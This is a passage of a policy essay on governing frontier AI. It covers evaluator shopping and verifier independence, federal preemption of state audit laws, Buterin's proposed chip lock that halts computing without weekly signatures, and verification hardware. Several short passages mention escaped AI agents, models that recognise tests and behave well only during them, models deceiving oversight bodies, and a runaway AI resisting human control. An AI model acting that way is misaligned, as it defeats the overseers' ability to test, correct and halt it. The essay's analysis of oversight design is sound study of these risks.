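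A pledge is weaker than a right of entry, however. Unless a law or an enforceable contract backs it, the company can limit what the evaluators see or send them away after an unwelcome report. Embedded evaluators might also become too friendly with the staff. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which keeps examiners at the largest American banks, regularly replaces the lead examiner to prevent this.

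### Shopping for a lenient verifier

Whether extra verifiers make people safer depends on whose verdict counts. The table shows the chance that a dangerous model gets through if each verifier has a 70% chance of catching a dangerous flaw and their mistakes are unrelated.

| Number of verifiers | The developer uses the most favourable verdict | An agency picks one verifier at random | Every verifier must approve |
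|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 30% | 3% |
| 5 | 83% | 30% | 0.2% |

The second column is a worst case, because a real developer can only guess from reputation which verifiers will be lenient. Requiring unanimity also blocks more harmless models. If each verifier wrongly rejects a harmless model 10% of the time, three of them together would block 27% of harmless models, which the decentralizing camp would dislike.

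Anthropic's June 2026 framework calls the danger "evaluator shopping" and suggests several remedies. A government agency could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and could randomly assign the best ones to developers when the stakes are high. A common fund could pay evaluators so that none depended on a particular developer. They might also have to wait before taking a job in the industry. The framework, unlike AB 1405, would have evaluators publish a review of the developer's risk report, including any disagreement about the level of risk.

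Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, show why it matters who pays a verifier. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found that Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's while only Moody's charged issuers. The difference disappeared once Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too.

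Competition did not correct this. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting default. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to improve private regulators, but here it seems to have served the companies being rated, which were the agencies' customers.

The best test of Anthropic's remedies is a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran it with 473 factories, which normally chose and paid their own auditors. For about half of the factories, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors for accuracy.

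Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less.

This is strong evidence for the package, though it can't show how much each part contributed. The repeat measurements may have been essential, and they are harder to arrange for AI because two competent, honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model would help someone make a virus, while a second inspector can measure the same chimney. An agency could at least have a second team rerun a sample of tests on the same version of the model.

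### Shared blind spots

Verifiers who are paid independently can still think alike and miss the same flaws. Suppose one in five dangerous flaws is undetectable by anyone's tests, and each verifier catches 70% of all dangerous flaws. If three verifiers must all approve a model, a dangerous one would get past them about 20% of the time, rather than the 3% expected if their errors were independent. Adding more verifiers would hardly help.

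Before the 2008 financial crisis, the credit rating agencies relied on similar assumptions about house prices, so investors who compared their ratings got little extra protection. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

AI evaluators could fail together if they used the same public benchmarks, or if a model recognised their tests and behaved well during them. They could also fail together if they relied on the same incomplete company reports. Such reports would not have revealed what OpenAI's and Anthropic's escaped agents were doing, because the companies did not know at the time.

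SB 813 could reduce the problem or make it worse. It lets each verifier propose its own methods, but it also directs the agency to align its criteria with existing auditing standards so that results are consistent and comparable. Comparable results help the public notice a lenient verifier. But a verifier needs the freedom and money to try a different test if it is to find something the others have missed.

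### Which government approves the verifiers

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would create a national system in which large developers undergo annual audits of whether they follow their safety frameworks. According to BillTrack50, licensed verifiers would also continually assess whether the largest developers' frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risk. These assessments would fill the gap in California's audits. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, a federal under secretary would license the verifiers, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, would monitor whether there were enough of them.

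As introduced, the bill would also have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the federal legislation would take over the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Illinois might therefore have lost its annual audits before the first one took place.

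On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would make federal law a minimum. It would override weaker state rules but let states keep more protective ones. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast reported that the full text had not appeared. The bill may lose its Republican support, since Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the revision and that Trahan might proceed without him.

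Obernolte wants one national standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, argued that inconsistent rules are especially costly for small businesses and could drive some services out of certain states (Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This worry is reasonable for AI law in general, but it hardly applies to audits under the FRONTIER Act, because the Act's compute threshold exempts almost every small company.

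Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, argued on the same panel that states can test different approaches. He criticized a proposed three-year freeze on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". His own experience suggests that the federal government can stop a state without such a freeze. In February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that Fiefia's bill on frontier developers was "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

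Making federal law a minimum does not settle who decides whether a state's rule is more protective. One state might let developers choose their auditors but require them to publish every report, while federal law assigned the auditors and kept the reports confidential. Neither rule is plainly stricter, so a court would probably have to compare them. Anthropic's framework would resolve doubtful cases in favour of the states. It would let Congress override state law only where a federal law was at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and only for the tasks Congress had expressly taken over.

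A federal minimum would let states restrict AI further, for example by requiring a second audit, but would not let them excuse developers from the federal one. Because developers offer the same models nationwide, the strictest state might in practice set the rule for everyone. This arrangement suits people who fear catastrophe better than people who fear overbearing government, although the second group may still prefer it to having one federal official decide who can be a verifier.

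### Many verifiers, few developers

Auditors usually work in markets with many customers. If the five leading American developers each bought one assessment a year, ten verifiers would compete for five contracts, and a verifier that offended one developer would lose a fifth of its possible customers. Pooled funding would remove the direct threat to its income, but the developers would still control access to the models and be the most likely future employers of the verifier's staff.

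A small market may not support many verifiers. Since Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 over its audits of Enron, four accounting firms have audited nearly all of America's largest companies. If only two or three organizations could assess a frontier model, a government would hesitate to disqualify one, just as it would to close one of three licensed developers.

More verifiers also mean more places from which someone could steal a dangerous model. An evaluator may need a version without safeguards, so Anthropic would require evaluators to secure that access in proportion to the danger. Such security is expensive for a university or a small nonprofit, which could leave the work to a few large firms.

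Several verifiers do spread the power to judge. A regulator would find it harder to suppress a warning or invent one if independent evaluators could examine the same model and publish their disagreements. This addresses part of Howard's objection to a single licensing board. But SB 813 has no rule for what happens when two verifiers disagree. The developer could release the model anyway, and a court might weigh the two opinions only after someone had been harmed.

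The developers would also keep their other sources of power, including the model weights, the computing capacity and the choice of when to release a model. California's two laws give a startup or university no right to use a model, even if every verifier finds it harmless.

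## Hardware that lets several parties jointly halt large-scale computing

A verifier can warn that a model is dangerous, but the developer can still run it on its own computers. Vitalik Buterin, whose theory of defensive technology is discussed in the section on cyber defence, has proposed making large AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies renew their permission every week. Withholding permission would stop even a company that had never signed an agreement, provided it used such chips.

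### The soft pause

In *d/acc*, Buterin presented the idea as a fallback in case legal liability proved too weak. The goal would be to be able to cut the world's available computing by about 90–99% for one or two years at a critical time, such as when a nearly superintelligent AI had started doing things that risked a catastrophe. He thinks a year of emergency effort could easily achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work.

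Each industrial AI chip would contain a small trusted chip that checks for three digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. Three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, would each issue a signature every week. If any signature were missing, the industrial chips would stop. Laptops and other consumer devices would not contain the trusted chip, which is one reason Buterin aims to halt less than 100% of computing.

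Permission that expires works better here than an order to stop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block a stop signal. An owner who blocked the weekly signatures that renew permission would only shut down their own chips.

Each week's signatures would work on every chip, so the three bodies could not keep an ally's data centre running while shutting down a rival's. To stop them from secretly giving the signatures only to an ally, the chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, where everyone else could copy them. Buterin wants this all-or-nothing design largely because he considers armies the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and expects governments to exempt them from ordinary safety laws.

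The drawback of equal treatment is that the bodies could not stop one reckless developer without stopping everyone else, including the people defending against that developer's model. The halt would also be slow. Chips that had just received their signatures would run for up to another week, whereas an emergency order can take a hosted model offline within hours.

### Two signatures or three

Under Buterin's rule, any one of the three bodies could halt most of the world's large-scale computing by refusing to sign. The halt becomes a joint decision only if the chips accept fewer than three signatures. Suppose the bodies err independently, and each has a 5% chance of refusing to sign when there is no danger and a 5% chance of signing when there is.

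| Signatures needed | Refusals that cause a halt | Chance of a wrongful halt | Chance of missing a real danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 14.3% | 0.0125% |
| Any two | 2 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Any one | 3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |

If the chips need all three signatures, they keep running in safe times only when nobody wrongly refuses, which has a probability of 0.95³, or 85.7%. They keep running during a real danger only when all three bodies wrongly sign, which has a probability of 0.05³. If any two signatures are enough, at least two bodies have to be wrong for either kind of failure:

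3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

So requiring the third signature makes wrongful halts about 20 times as common and missed dangers about 58 times as rare. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the danger is real and how bad each mistake would be. If *d* is the share of decisions in which the danger is real, requiring all three signatures is better than requiring two when

cost of a missed danger ÷ cost of a wrongful halt > 19 × (1 − *d*) ÷ *d*

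If the danger is real in one decision out of 100, a missed danger has to be about 1,900 times as bad as a wrongful halt. Someone who expects a missed danger to end in human extinction will easily accept that ratio, while someone who expects a serious but survivable cyberattack probably won't, and would choose two signatures.

The 5% can't be a weekly rate, because if each of the three bodies wrongly refused its weekly signature 5% of the time, the chips would stop about once every seven weeks. To keep the chance of a wrongful halt to 5% a year under Buterin's rule, each body could miss a signature only about once in 58 years. A lost key, a court order or a strike could cause a miss. The bodies could sign several weeks ahead to leave room for accidents, but then a deliberate halt would take several weeks to begin.

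The mistakes may well not be independent, because the three bodies would probably rely on the same test results and intelligence reports. A model that deceived one of them might therefore deceive them all. Suppose two of the five percentage points come from errors that all three share. If the chips need all three signatures, the chance of missing a real danger rises from 0.0125% to about 2%. If they need only two, it rises from 0.7% to about 2.3%. Requiring the third signature then adds very little protection but still makes wrongful halts much more common.

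Some refusals would also be deliberate. A body that answered mainly to countries with few AI chips would lose little from a halt, so it could threaten one to win a concession on trade or debt. Requiring only two signatures would remove this threat unless two bodies worked together.

### Checking compliance without seeing secrets

Before accepting such a lock, a government would want to know that its rivals' chips had it too and that nobody was secretly training a model during a halt. But companies and armies won't let a rival's inspectors read their models, data or code.

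Petrie and colleagues' solution is a security system they call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A tamper-proof case would hold the AI chip and a second processor, the guarantee processor, which has access to everything that enters and leaves the chip. To prove that a model stayed below a limit on training compute, the system would work as follows:

1. Each guarantee processor counts the operations its chip has contributed to a result, and attaches a signed receipt to that result.
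2. When chips combine their results, the processors add up the receipts, keeping track of where each operation came from so that they don't count it twice.
3. The final receipt states only that the total is below the limit.

Suppose three groups of chips contribute 4, 3 and 2 × 10²⁵ operations to a model. The total is 9 × 10²⁵, but the inspector learns only that it is less than 10²⁶ and learns nothing about the model's design or data.

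Proving that no secret training took place is harder, because the owner has to account for all the chips' time. Suppose a data centre can perform 4 × 10²⁵ operations in three months, and its owner has receipts showing that 3.7 × 10²⁵ of those were used for permitted work or not used at all. The remaining 0.3 × 10²⁵ is too little for a forbidden training run of 10²⁵ operations.

The same hardware could run a safety test without showing the evaluator the model's weights or showing the developer the questions. Researchers have built a prototype using the security features of existing chips.

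A guarantee processor can record that a model is searching a program for flaws, but not whether the user plans to repair or exploit them. It also can't automatically test whether a model is "safe", because nobody can yet define the term precisely enough. A developer might also evade a compute limit by building a large system out of several smaller models that each fall below it. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single large model, and suggest setting limits low enough to account for this workaround.

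*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines the wider problem of a state determined to cheat. Such a state could obey every rule in the data centres it declares and break them in one it hides. Inspectors therefore have to check the declared computing and search for undeclared computing, and a cheat will exploit whichever check is weaker. The paper describes six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle be sufficient on its own if fully developed.

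| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a record of its work for confidential analysis | The chip's maker may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have inspected copy the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power meters, for example, show how much computing took place, and inspectors rerun part of the declared work | Technical problems remain, and the reruns need separate trusted computers |
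| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the others | Third parties cannot easily confirm the findings |

The RAND working paper, which had not gone through peer review, draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews. Baker and colleagues think states could start using the last three layers fairly soon, because those layers need no new technology. They expect cheaters to be able to get around the three technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress.

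Fast detection matters more than perfect detection, as a calculation loosely based on Petrie and colleagues' game theory model shows. Suppose a country values the present balance of power at 1, winning an AI race at 1.5, and losing or suffering a catastrophe at 0. If cheating gives it a 75% chance of winning, and the uncontrolled race that follows has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the expected value of cheating is 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, barely more than the value of the present balance. If other countries detect the cheating sooner and cut its chance of winning to 50%, the expected value falls to about 0.68, and the country does better by not cheating. A government that considers victory three times as good as the present balance would still cheat.

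### What existed by late 2026

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes FlexHEGs as still a concept in mid-2025 and recommends developing two simpler mechanisms in parallel. One is offline licensing, under which a chip needs a licence that its owner must keep renewing. The other is the fixed set, a group of chips that can exchange data quickly only with one another, which prevents anyone from combining many small groups into a large cluster. Some AI chips already offered confidential computing, which encrypts data while the chip works on it and can prove how the chip is set up. But in April 2025, confidential computing did not yet work for jobs spread across several chips, which include every frontier training run.

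The most advanced legislation, the US Chip Security Act, has the narrower purpose of stopping smugglers from taking American AI chips to China. The bill would require location verification, according to a congressional press release relayed in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 compelled neither location tracking nor remote shutdown.

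Under the committee's text, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be software, hardware or just periodic inspections. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move smuggled chips out of the building first. Rehman adds that nuclear inspectors avoid this problem by arriving at random or with little warning. The objection is sound, though Rehman claims no legal expertise.

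Under the strictest option, each chip would answer a signal from a trusted computer at a known location. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of that computer. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. This method is precise enough to show roughly which country a chip is in.

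The American chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not confirm this, but on 30 November it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use software that can track the chips' location for government audits.

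By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the agreed version would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The bill was not yet law. In May, the Senate had passed a separate bill that resembles Baker and colleagues' whistleblower layer, under which people who reported illegal chip exports could receive 10 to 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

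These measures would help with only part of a soft pause. Buterin mentions registering hardware and verifying its location as simpler ways to make a pause possible, and the Chip Security Act would do some of that for exported chips. The Act would not cover chips that stay in the United States or give any foreign or international body a say. Buterin criticizes export controls for being one-sided in this way, since they assume that one side is trustworthy and the other is not, and he would rather limit everyone on equal terms. A Chinese official could reasonably see American chip tracking as a step towards American control, and become less willing to accept any lock.

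### A switch is also a form of power

For the decentralizing camp, the obvious objection is that a device built to prevent domination could become a means of it. Whoever controlled the signatures could stop most of the world's AI. Petrie and colleagues concede that a global system for controlling computing could be badly abused, and offer several ways to reduce the danger:

- Several major states would have to approve every rule, so that none could use the system for its own political ends.
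- Some uses would always remain possible, such as work on small clusters or with models already approved as safe. The report compares this to a bill of rights.
- Chip owners could commit themselves to a rule for a fixed period, on condition that their rivals did the same.
- The hardware could verify compliance but have no power to stop anything.

The last option would remove the switch, and with it the ability to halt a developer who ignores the rules. If the bill of rights prevents anyone from changing the permitted uses, nobody can reliably fix a loophole in them.

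FlexHEGs also create a surveillance risk that Buterin's lock does not. The guarantee processors must be updated to address new risks, so they might require an update every few months and stop the chip without it. Whoever approves the updates could later add a rule that makes chips report on their users. The original design would have permanently blocked such updates. Petrie and colleagues think a permanent block is probably infeasible in early versions, and see little reason to expect the people in charge of the rules to restrict themselves. Buterin's lock is much cruder, since it only checks for three signatures, but that is an advantage for people who fear surveillance, because the lock doesn't need information about who owns a chip or what the chip is doing.

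But a halt would not weaken the leading companies relative to everyone else. They would still have the best models when it ended, while a startup that rented its chips might have gone bankrupt. The European customers who lost access to Fable in June 2026 would benefit if one of the three bodies represented them, but only if the rules let that body help keep the chips running. If every signature is required, an American-controlled body could still cut them off alone.

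Buterin also leaves out the hardest political details. He doesn't name the three bodies or say what evidence would justify a refusal to sign. One critic, quoted by Coinlive, called the pause naive without military enforcement and was sure such enforcement would not happen. Buterin agreed it would be daunting, but replied that nearly every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is difficult.

### Old chips and small computers

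The centralizing camp worries instead that too much computing would escape the lock, because the chips already in data centres don't have it. Even if every new industrial chip did, the old ones would only gradually matter less. If the world's AI computing capacity doubled every year and nobody retired an old chip, the old chips would still provide half of all capacity after one year. Their share would take about three years and four months to fall to 10%, the most that Buterin's plan allows, and twice as long to fall to 1%. If capacity tripled every year, these times would be about two and four years.

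Engineers might shorten the wait by adapting chips that are already in use. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers retrofitted hardware and changes to firmware and software as well as new designs. Seals and cameras could show whether anyone had tampered with an older machine, but no such protection is perfect, so inspectors would still have to visit. They would also have to monitor chip factories, because a country that can make its own advanced chips could leave the agreement by making them without the lock. It would need time to make enough of them to matter, which would give the other parties some warning.

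Even if every industrial chip had the lock, it would not stop small-scale computing. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, since checking anything smaller could mean intruding on people's own computers. Training a frontier model takes that much computing, but running a downloaded one takes far less. FlexHEGs could close this gap by encrypting the most capable models so that only approved chips could run them. That would end open release for those models, and open release is one of the main things the decentralizing camp wants.

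A soft pause is tolerable to that camp largely because it exempts small computers. During a halt, people could still use open-weight models on their own machines while most of the large companies' services were down. The exemption also means a pause would do little against a terrorist who had already downloaded a dangerous model.

Buterin's scheme is better suited to loss of control. He thinks cutting the available computing to a tenth or a hundredth could decide whether a runaway AI wins a fast-moving struggle against the people trying to stop it. But he calls the pause a stopgap, because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. People would have to use the one or two years it gained to build defences against hacking and engineered disease.

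## How the cases compare, and when agreement only postpones the conflict

The table lists the nine arrangements, counting cyber and biological defence as one. The last column gives each arrangement's status in early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Who judges | What follows | Can anyone reverse it? | Does it bind outsiders? | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test for gpt-oss | An altered model reaches High | OpenAI | The weights stay private | A refusal, yes; a release, no | No | gpt-oss stayed below High; later leading models reached it and stayed closed |
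| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute | European Commission, then the EU's courts | Safety duties and no open-source exemption | Yes, except for published weights | Foreign providers on the EU market, but not thieves or most people who alter a model | The duties apply; enforcement has mostly meant questions |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | A dangerous ability without matching protections | Anthropic | Originally a pause, now a delay in two situations | Yes, Anthropic can | No | Anthropic added protections in 2025 and rewrote the pause in 2026 |
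| Antitrust relief for delayed releases | A set date and a passed evaluation | An independent evaluator | The developer publishes weights | No | No | Still a proposal |
| Jayapal's charter | Doing AI business, or releasing a high-risk system | A new authority, or Congress for large companies | Permission or refusal | Yes, by revocation or after ten years | Only if they do business in the United States | Still a framework |
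| Emergency order of June 2026 | A security risk, in officials' view | Commerce Department | The model needs a licence | Yes | Not foreign developers | Anthropic switched off two models; the department lifted the order after 18 days |
| Money for defence | None | Whoever pays | Patches, air filters, vaccine factories | Funding can stop, but finished work remains | No, but it protects against them | People find software flaws faster than they fix them; most biological measures are years away |
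| California's verifiers | A developer hires one | The verifier | A report that courts may consider | Yes | No | The state has until 2028 to set its criteria |
| Buterin's chip lock | A missing weekly signature | Any one of three international bodies | Most large-scale computing stops | Yes, once all three sign | Yes, if they use locked chips | Nobody has built it |

Most of these arrangements do little to keep catastrophic capability from people outside the deal. Only the chip lock would stop a developer who had not agreed to anything. Funding for defence doesn't restrict anyone, but a patched server is harder to attack, whoever the attacker is. The European Union can fine a foreign company that offers a model in Europe, but it has no power over someone unknown who removes the safeguards from a downloaded copy.

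Whether control stays reversible depends mostly on whether anyone has published the weights. If nobody has, outsiders still need a way to make the decision-maker reverse a decision. A provider can take the European Commission to court, but a researcher who thinks OpenAI or Anthropic has drawn its line in the wrong place can only complain.

Most of the arrangements name someone to decide when the two fears conflict, but none specifies how much remaining risk is too much in a hard case. The parties have left that question to the decision-maker, who will have to answer it while a particular model is waiting for release. Lawyers have long studied deferred conflicts of this kind.

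### Agreeing on actions and agreeing on words

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how people can agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. Judges may agree on who should win a case, and on a narrow reason why, without sharing a theory of justice. When an abstract principle divides them, they look for agreement on something more specific. Sunstein thinks this makes society more stable and lets people who differ deeply show each other respect.

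People also do the reverse, agreeing on abstract phrases such as freedom of speech before they agree on what those phrases require. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, writes that such agreements help people write a constitution.

Specific and abstract agreements postpone different disputes. People who agree to permit a particular pamphlet can let it appear while they keep arguing about the principle, but people who agree only on free speech still have to decide whether to permit the pamphlet. Paying a hospital to install its security updates is a specific agreement that Howard and Amodei could both support for their own reasons. The Carnegie group's principle that release should depend on marginal risk is an abstract one.

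The important words in an if-then commitment are often abstract, even though it looks specific because it names an ability and a response. OpenAI, for example, promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm. The signatories therefore postpone their main disagreement until a model arrives.

### When leaving a question open is wise

Ginsburg and Dixon (2011), in *Deciding not to decide*, studied a deliberate form of deferral, in which a constitution mentions an issue but leaves the rules to a future legislature. They checked 981 national constitutions for 120 such issues and found that 59% left at least one to ordinary law, most often the question of who qualifies for citizenship.

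They explain the practice by two kinds of cost. Decision costs are the time and trouble of reaching agreement, which rise when the parties hide information, distrust each other or hold out for better terms. Error costs are the losses from a rule that turns out to be wrong. Deferral can lower decision costs because people can agree that there should be a rule before they agree on its content. It can also lower error costs because a later legislature will know more and can change an ordinary law more easily than a constitution.

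South Africa's 1996 constitution requires the state to help citizens gain access to land but leaves the method to legislation. When the first system of grants worked less well than its designers had hoped, officials could change it without amending the constitution.

Constitutions with more of these clauses generally lasted longer. Each extra clause was associated with about a 5% lower risk of replacement, after allowing for wealth, democracy and ethnic division. This doesn't prove that the clauses helped, since parties who trust each other may be both more willing to leave things open and more likely to keep their constitution. Ginsburg and Dixon expect very heavy deferral to make constitutions less durable.

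AI seems a good candidate for deferral, since the facts are uncertain and a wrong decision to publish a model can't be reversed. But the stakes are also high, and Ginsburg and Dixon think deferral is most dangerous when they are. Iraq's constitution left parliament to decide much of how oil revenue would be shared. By 2011 parliament had still not passed a national oil law, and the Kurdish region had claimed the authority to pass its own. Brazil's 1988 constitution needed 314 new laws and 56 complementary acts, by one count. A divided Congress left many of the questions open, so the president and the courts answered them. With AI models, the developer can act when nobody else has decided.

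For high-stakes questions, Ginsburg and Dixon recommend a temporary rule that applies until someone makes the permanent one. Australia's founders did this for federal elections, setting rules on who could vote that lasted until parliament replaced them. An AI agreement would similarly need a rule for whether a model stays private or becomes available if the judge misses the deadline.

They also consider a less flattering explanation, that drafters put off hard decisions to take immediate credit for an agreement. They think this fits badly with what is known about constitution-makers, who usually care about the long term. The explanation is harder to dismiss for a minister or chief executive who announces a safety promise at a summit and may leave office before anyone has to keep it.

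### Why a promise is easier to sign than to keep

A simple example shows how a sincere promise can fail. Suppose a developer considers promising to stop training if its models ever show a certain ability. It thinks there is a 10% chance that they will. Stopping would lose it 100 units of value, and making the promise would gain it 20 in the meantime, perhaps because customers would trust it more. The expected loss is 10% × 100 = 10, so the developer makes the promise and expects to end up 10 ahead.

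Once a model shows the ability, stopping would cost the developer 100 for certain, and the developer keeps the 20 it has already received whatever happens next. Even if it signed sincerely, a developer that considers only its own costs will keep the promise only if breaking it would cost more than 100.

The penalty can be a fine, a lost contract or a ruined reputation. If these add up to only 30, the developer will accept the penalty and carry on. A developer that foresees this will find the promise more attractive, because its expected loss is now 3 instead of 10. A weak penalty therefore makes developers more willing to sign, but makes signing weaker evidence that they will comply. A developer that intends to comply loses nothing by accepting a penalty of 110 or even 1,000, provided it trusts the judge not to find the ability where there is none. Refusing any penalty is a reason to doubt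 the promise, or at least to ask why the developer distrusts the judge.

OpenAI made an unusually large promise of this kind in its charter. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that the company committed to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help that project instead. A company that expects to lead can easily make such a promise. If OpenAI fell behind, it could still deny that the rival was close enough or careful enough for the promise to apply.

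Now suppose the other party is a government that thinks the ability has a 90% chance of appearing. It puts the value of the halt at 100 and the loss from leaving the developer alone until then at 20.

| | Developer | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Its estimate of the chance | 10% | 90% |
| Effect before the trigger | +20 | −20 |
| Effect of the halt | −100 | +100 |
| Expected result at signing | +10 | +70 |
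| Result of complying after the trigger | −100 | +100 |

Together they expect to be 80 better off, although in this example whatever one gains the other loses. With a shared forecast, their expected results would add up to zero. The 80 comes entirely from their disagreement:

(90% − 10%) × 100 = 80

The developer signs only if it puts the chance below 20%, and the government only if it puts it above 20%. They agree because they expect different futures, like two people making a bet. Once the outcome is known, one of them has lost and still has to honor the agreement. Real conflicts are usually less extreme because the developer would also suffer in a catastrophe. It therefore loses less by stopping, though not much less if it expects a rival to continue.

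The American constitution of 1787 contained a bet like this. Southern delegates let Congress regulate commerce by a simple majority, and in return Congress could not interfere with the slave trade for twenty years. Some historians think the southerners expected settlement of the southwest to give them control by then. As Ginsburg and Dixon recount, the population grew in the northwest instead. Congress banned the import of enslaved people from 1 January 1808, the first day it could. The date worked as a trigger because nobody could dispute that it had arrived. But the clause did not settle whether slavery itself would continue, and that conflict ended in civil war.

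Whether a model has a dangerous ability is much easier to dispute than whether a date has passed. Suppose the developer and the government hold the same opposed views about one particular model, and a test gives a positive result for 80% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones. After a positive result, the government should raise its estimate from 90% to 96%, and the developer should raise its estimate from 10% to only about 23%. Both have reasoned correctly, but the government now thinks the developer is breaking its word, and the developer thinks the trigger has not been reached.

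### Delay that gains something

Better evidence can narrow this gap. If the test were positive for 95% of dangerous models and only 2% of harmless ones, a positive result would raise the same developer's estimate that the model is dangerous from 10% to 84%. A deferral is useful if it funds such a test and gets both sides to accept the test before they see the result. Regular laboratory trials with novices might provide such a test for biology.

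People can also call for more evidence to avoid deciding. Bateman and colleagues warned that people with an interest in delay could exploit the limits of AI testing, as others had done with tobacco and greenhouse gases. They added that even good tests might leave people disagreeing about where the danger begins. A deadline for deciding with whatever evidence is available protects against both problems.

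Time also helps if someone uses it to build defences. These reduce the harm from a mistaken release, so less depends on the disputed judgment. Early DNA screening and faster patching would provide some of this protection whichever forecast proved right.

Delay can also build trust in the judge. *Living to Fight Another Day* (Dixon and Issacharoff, 2016) examines how courts in Germany, India, Colombia and Indonesia have put off decisions, partly to secure the political conditions they need to review governments effectively. An American example is *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), in which the Supreme Court claimed the power to strike down acts of Congress but gave President Jefferson's government no order to defy. A new AI verifier could likewise start with models that few people want to fight over, and publish its reasoning, before it has to judge a frontier release. Dixon and Issacharoff also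 warn that delay sometimes only postpones an inevitable conflict.

A review can come too early, as it did in Iraq. The constitution called for a committee to propose amendments within four months. Forming the committee took nearly a year, and its proposals then stalled in parliament because the same factions still opposed each other. In Canada, the attempt at revision came too late. Politicians fought in 1982 over a clause that lets legislatures override certain rights. By 2006 the clause had become so familiar that the Liberal leader, Paul Martin, found little support for a proposal to prevent its use.

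An agreement on AI policy could be reviewed too early or too late. A review after six months might find the same companies making the same arguments. After five years, many businesses would depend on whichever arrangement was in place. Startups already run products on open models they would not want to lose, while the leading companies make their money from closed ones.

In the model, this hardening raises the cost of compliance. If stopping costs 100 in the first year and 20% more each year after that, a fixed penalty of 110 is enough to enforce the promise in the first year but not in the second, when stopping costs 120. Before signing, the parties should be able to say what will have improved by the time of the trigger and who is paying for the improvement. If they can't, they would probably do better to have the argument now.

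### Terms that make a promise easier to keep

The parties should appoint the judge before they know whom the judgment will favour. In the 1990s, Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party pushed for limits on the presidency because it expected to do better in parliamentary elections. It then won the presidency in 2000, and the limits applied to its own president. When people don't know which side they will be on, they have a reason to accept rules they could tolerate on either.

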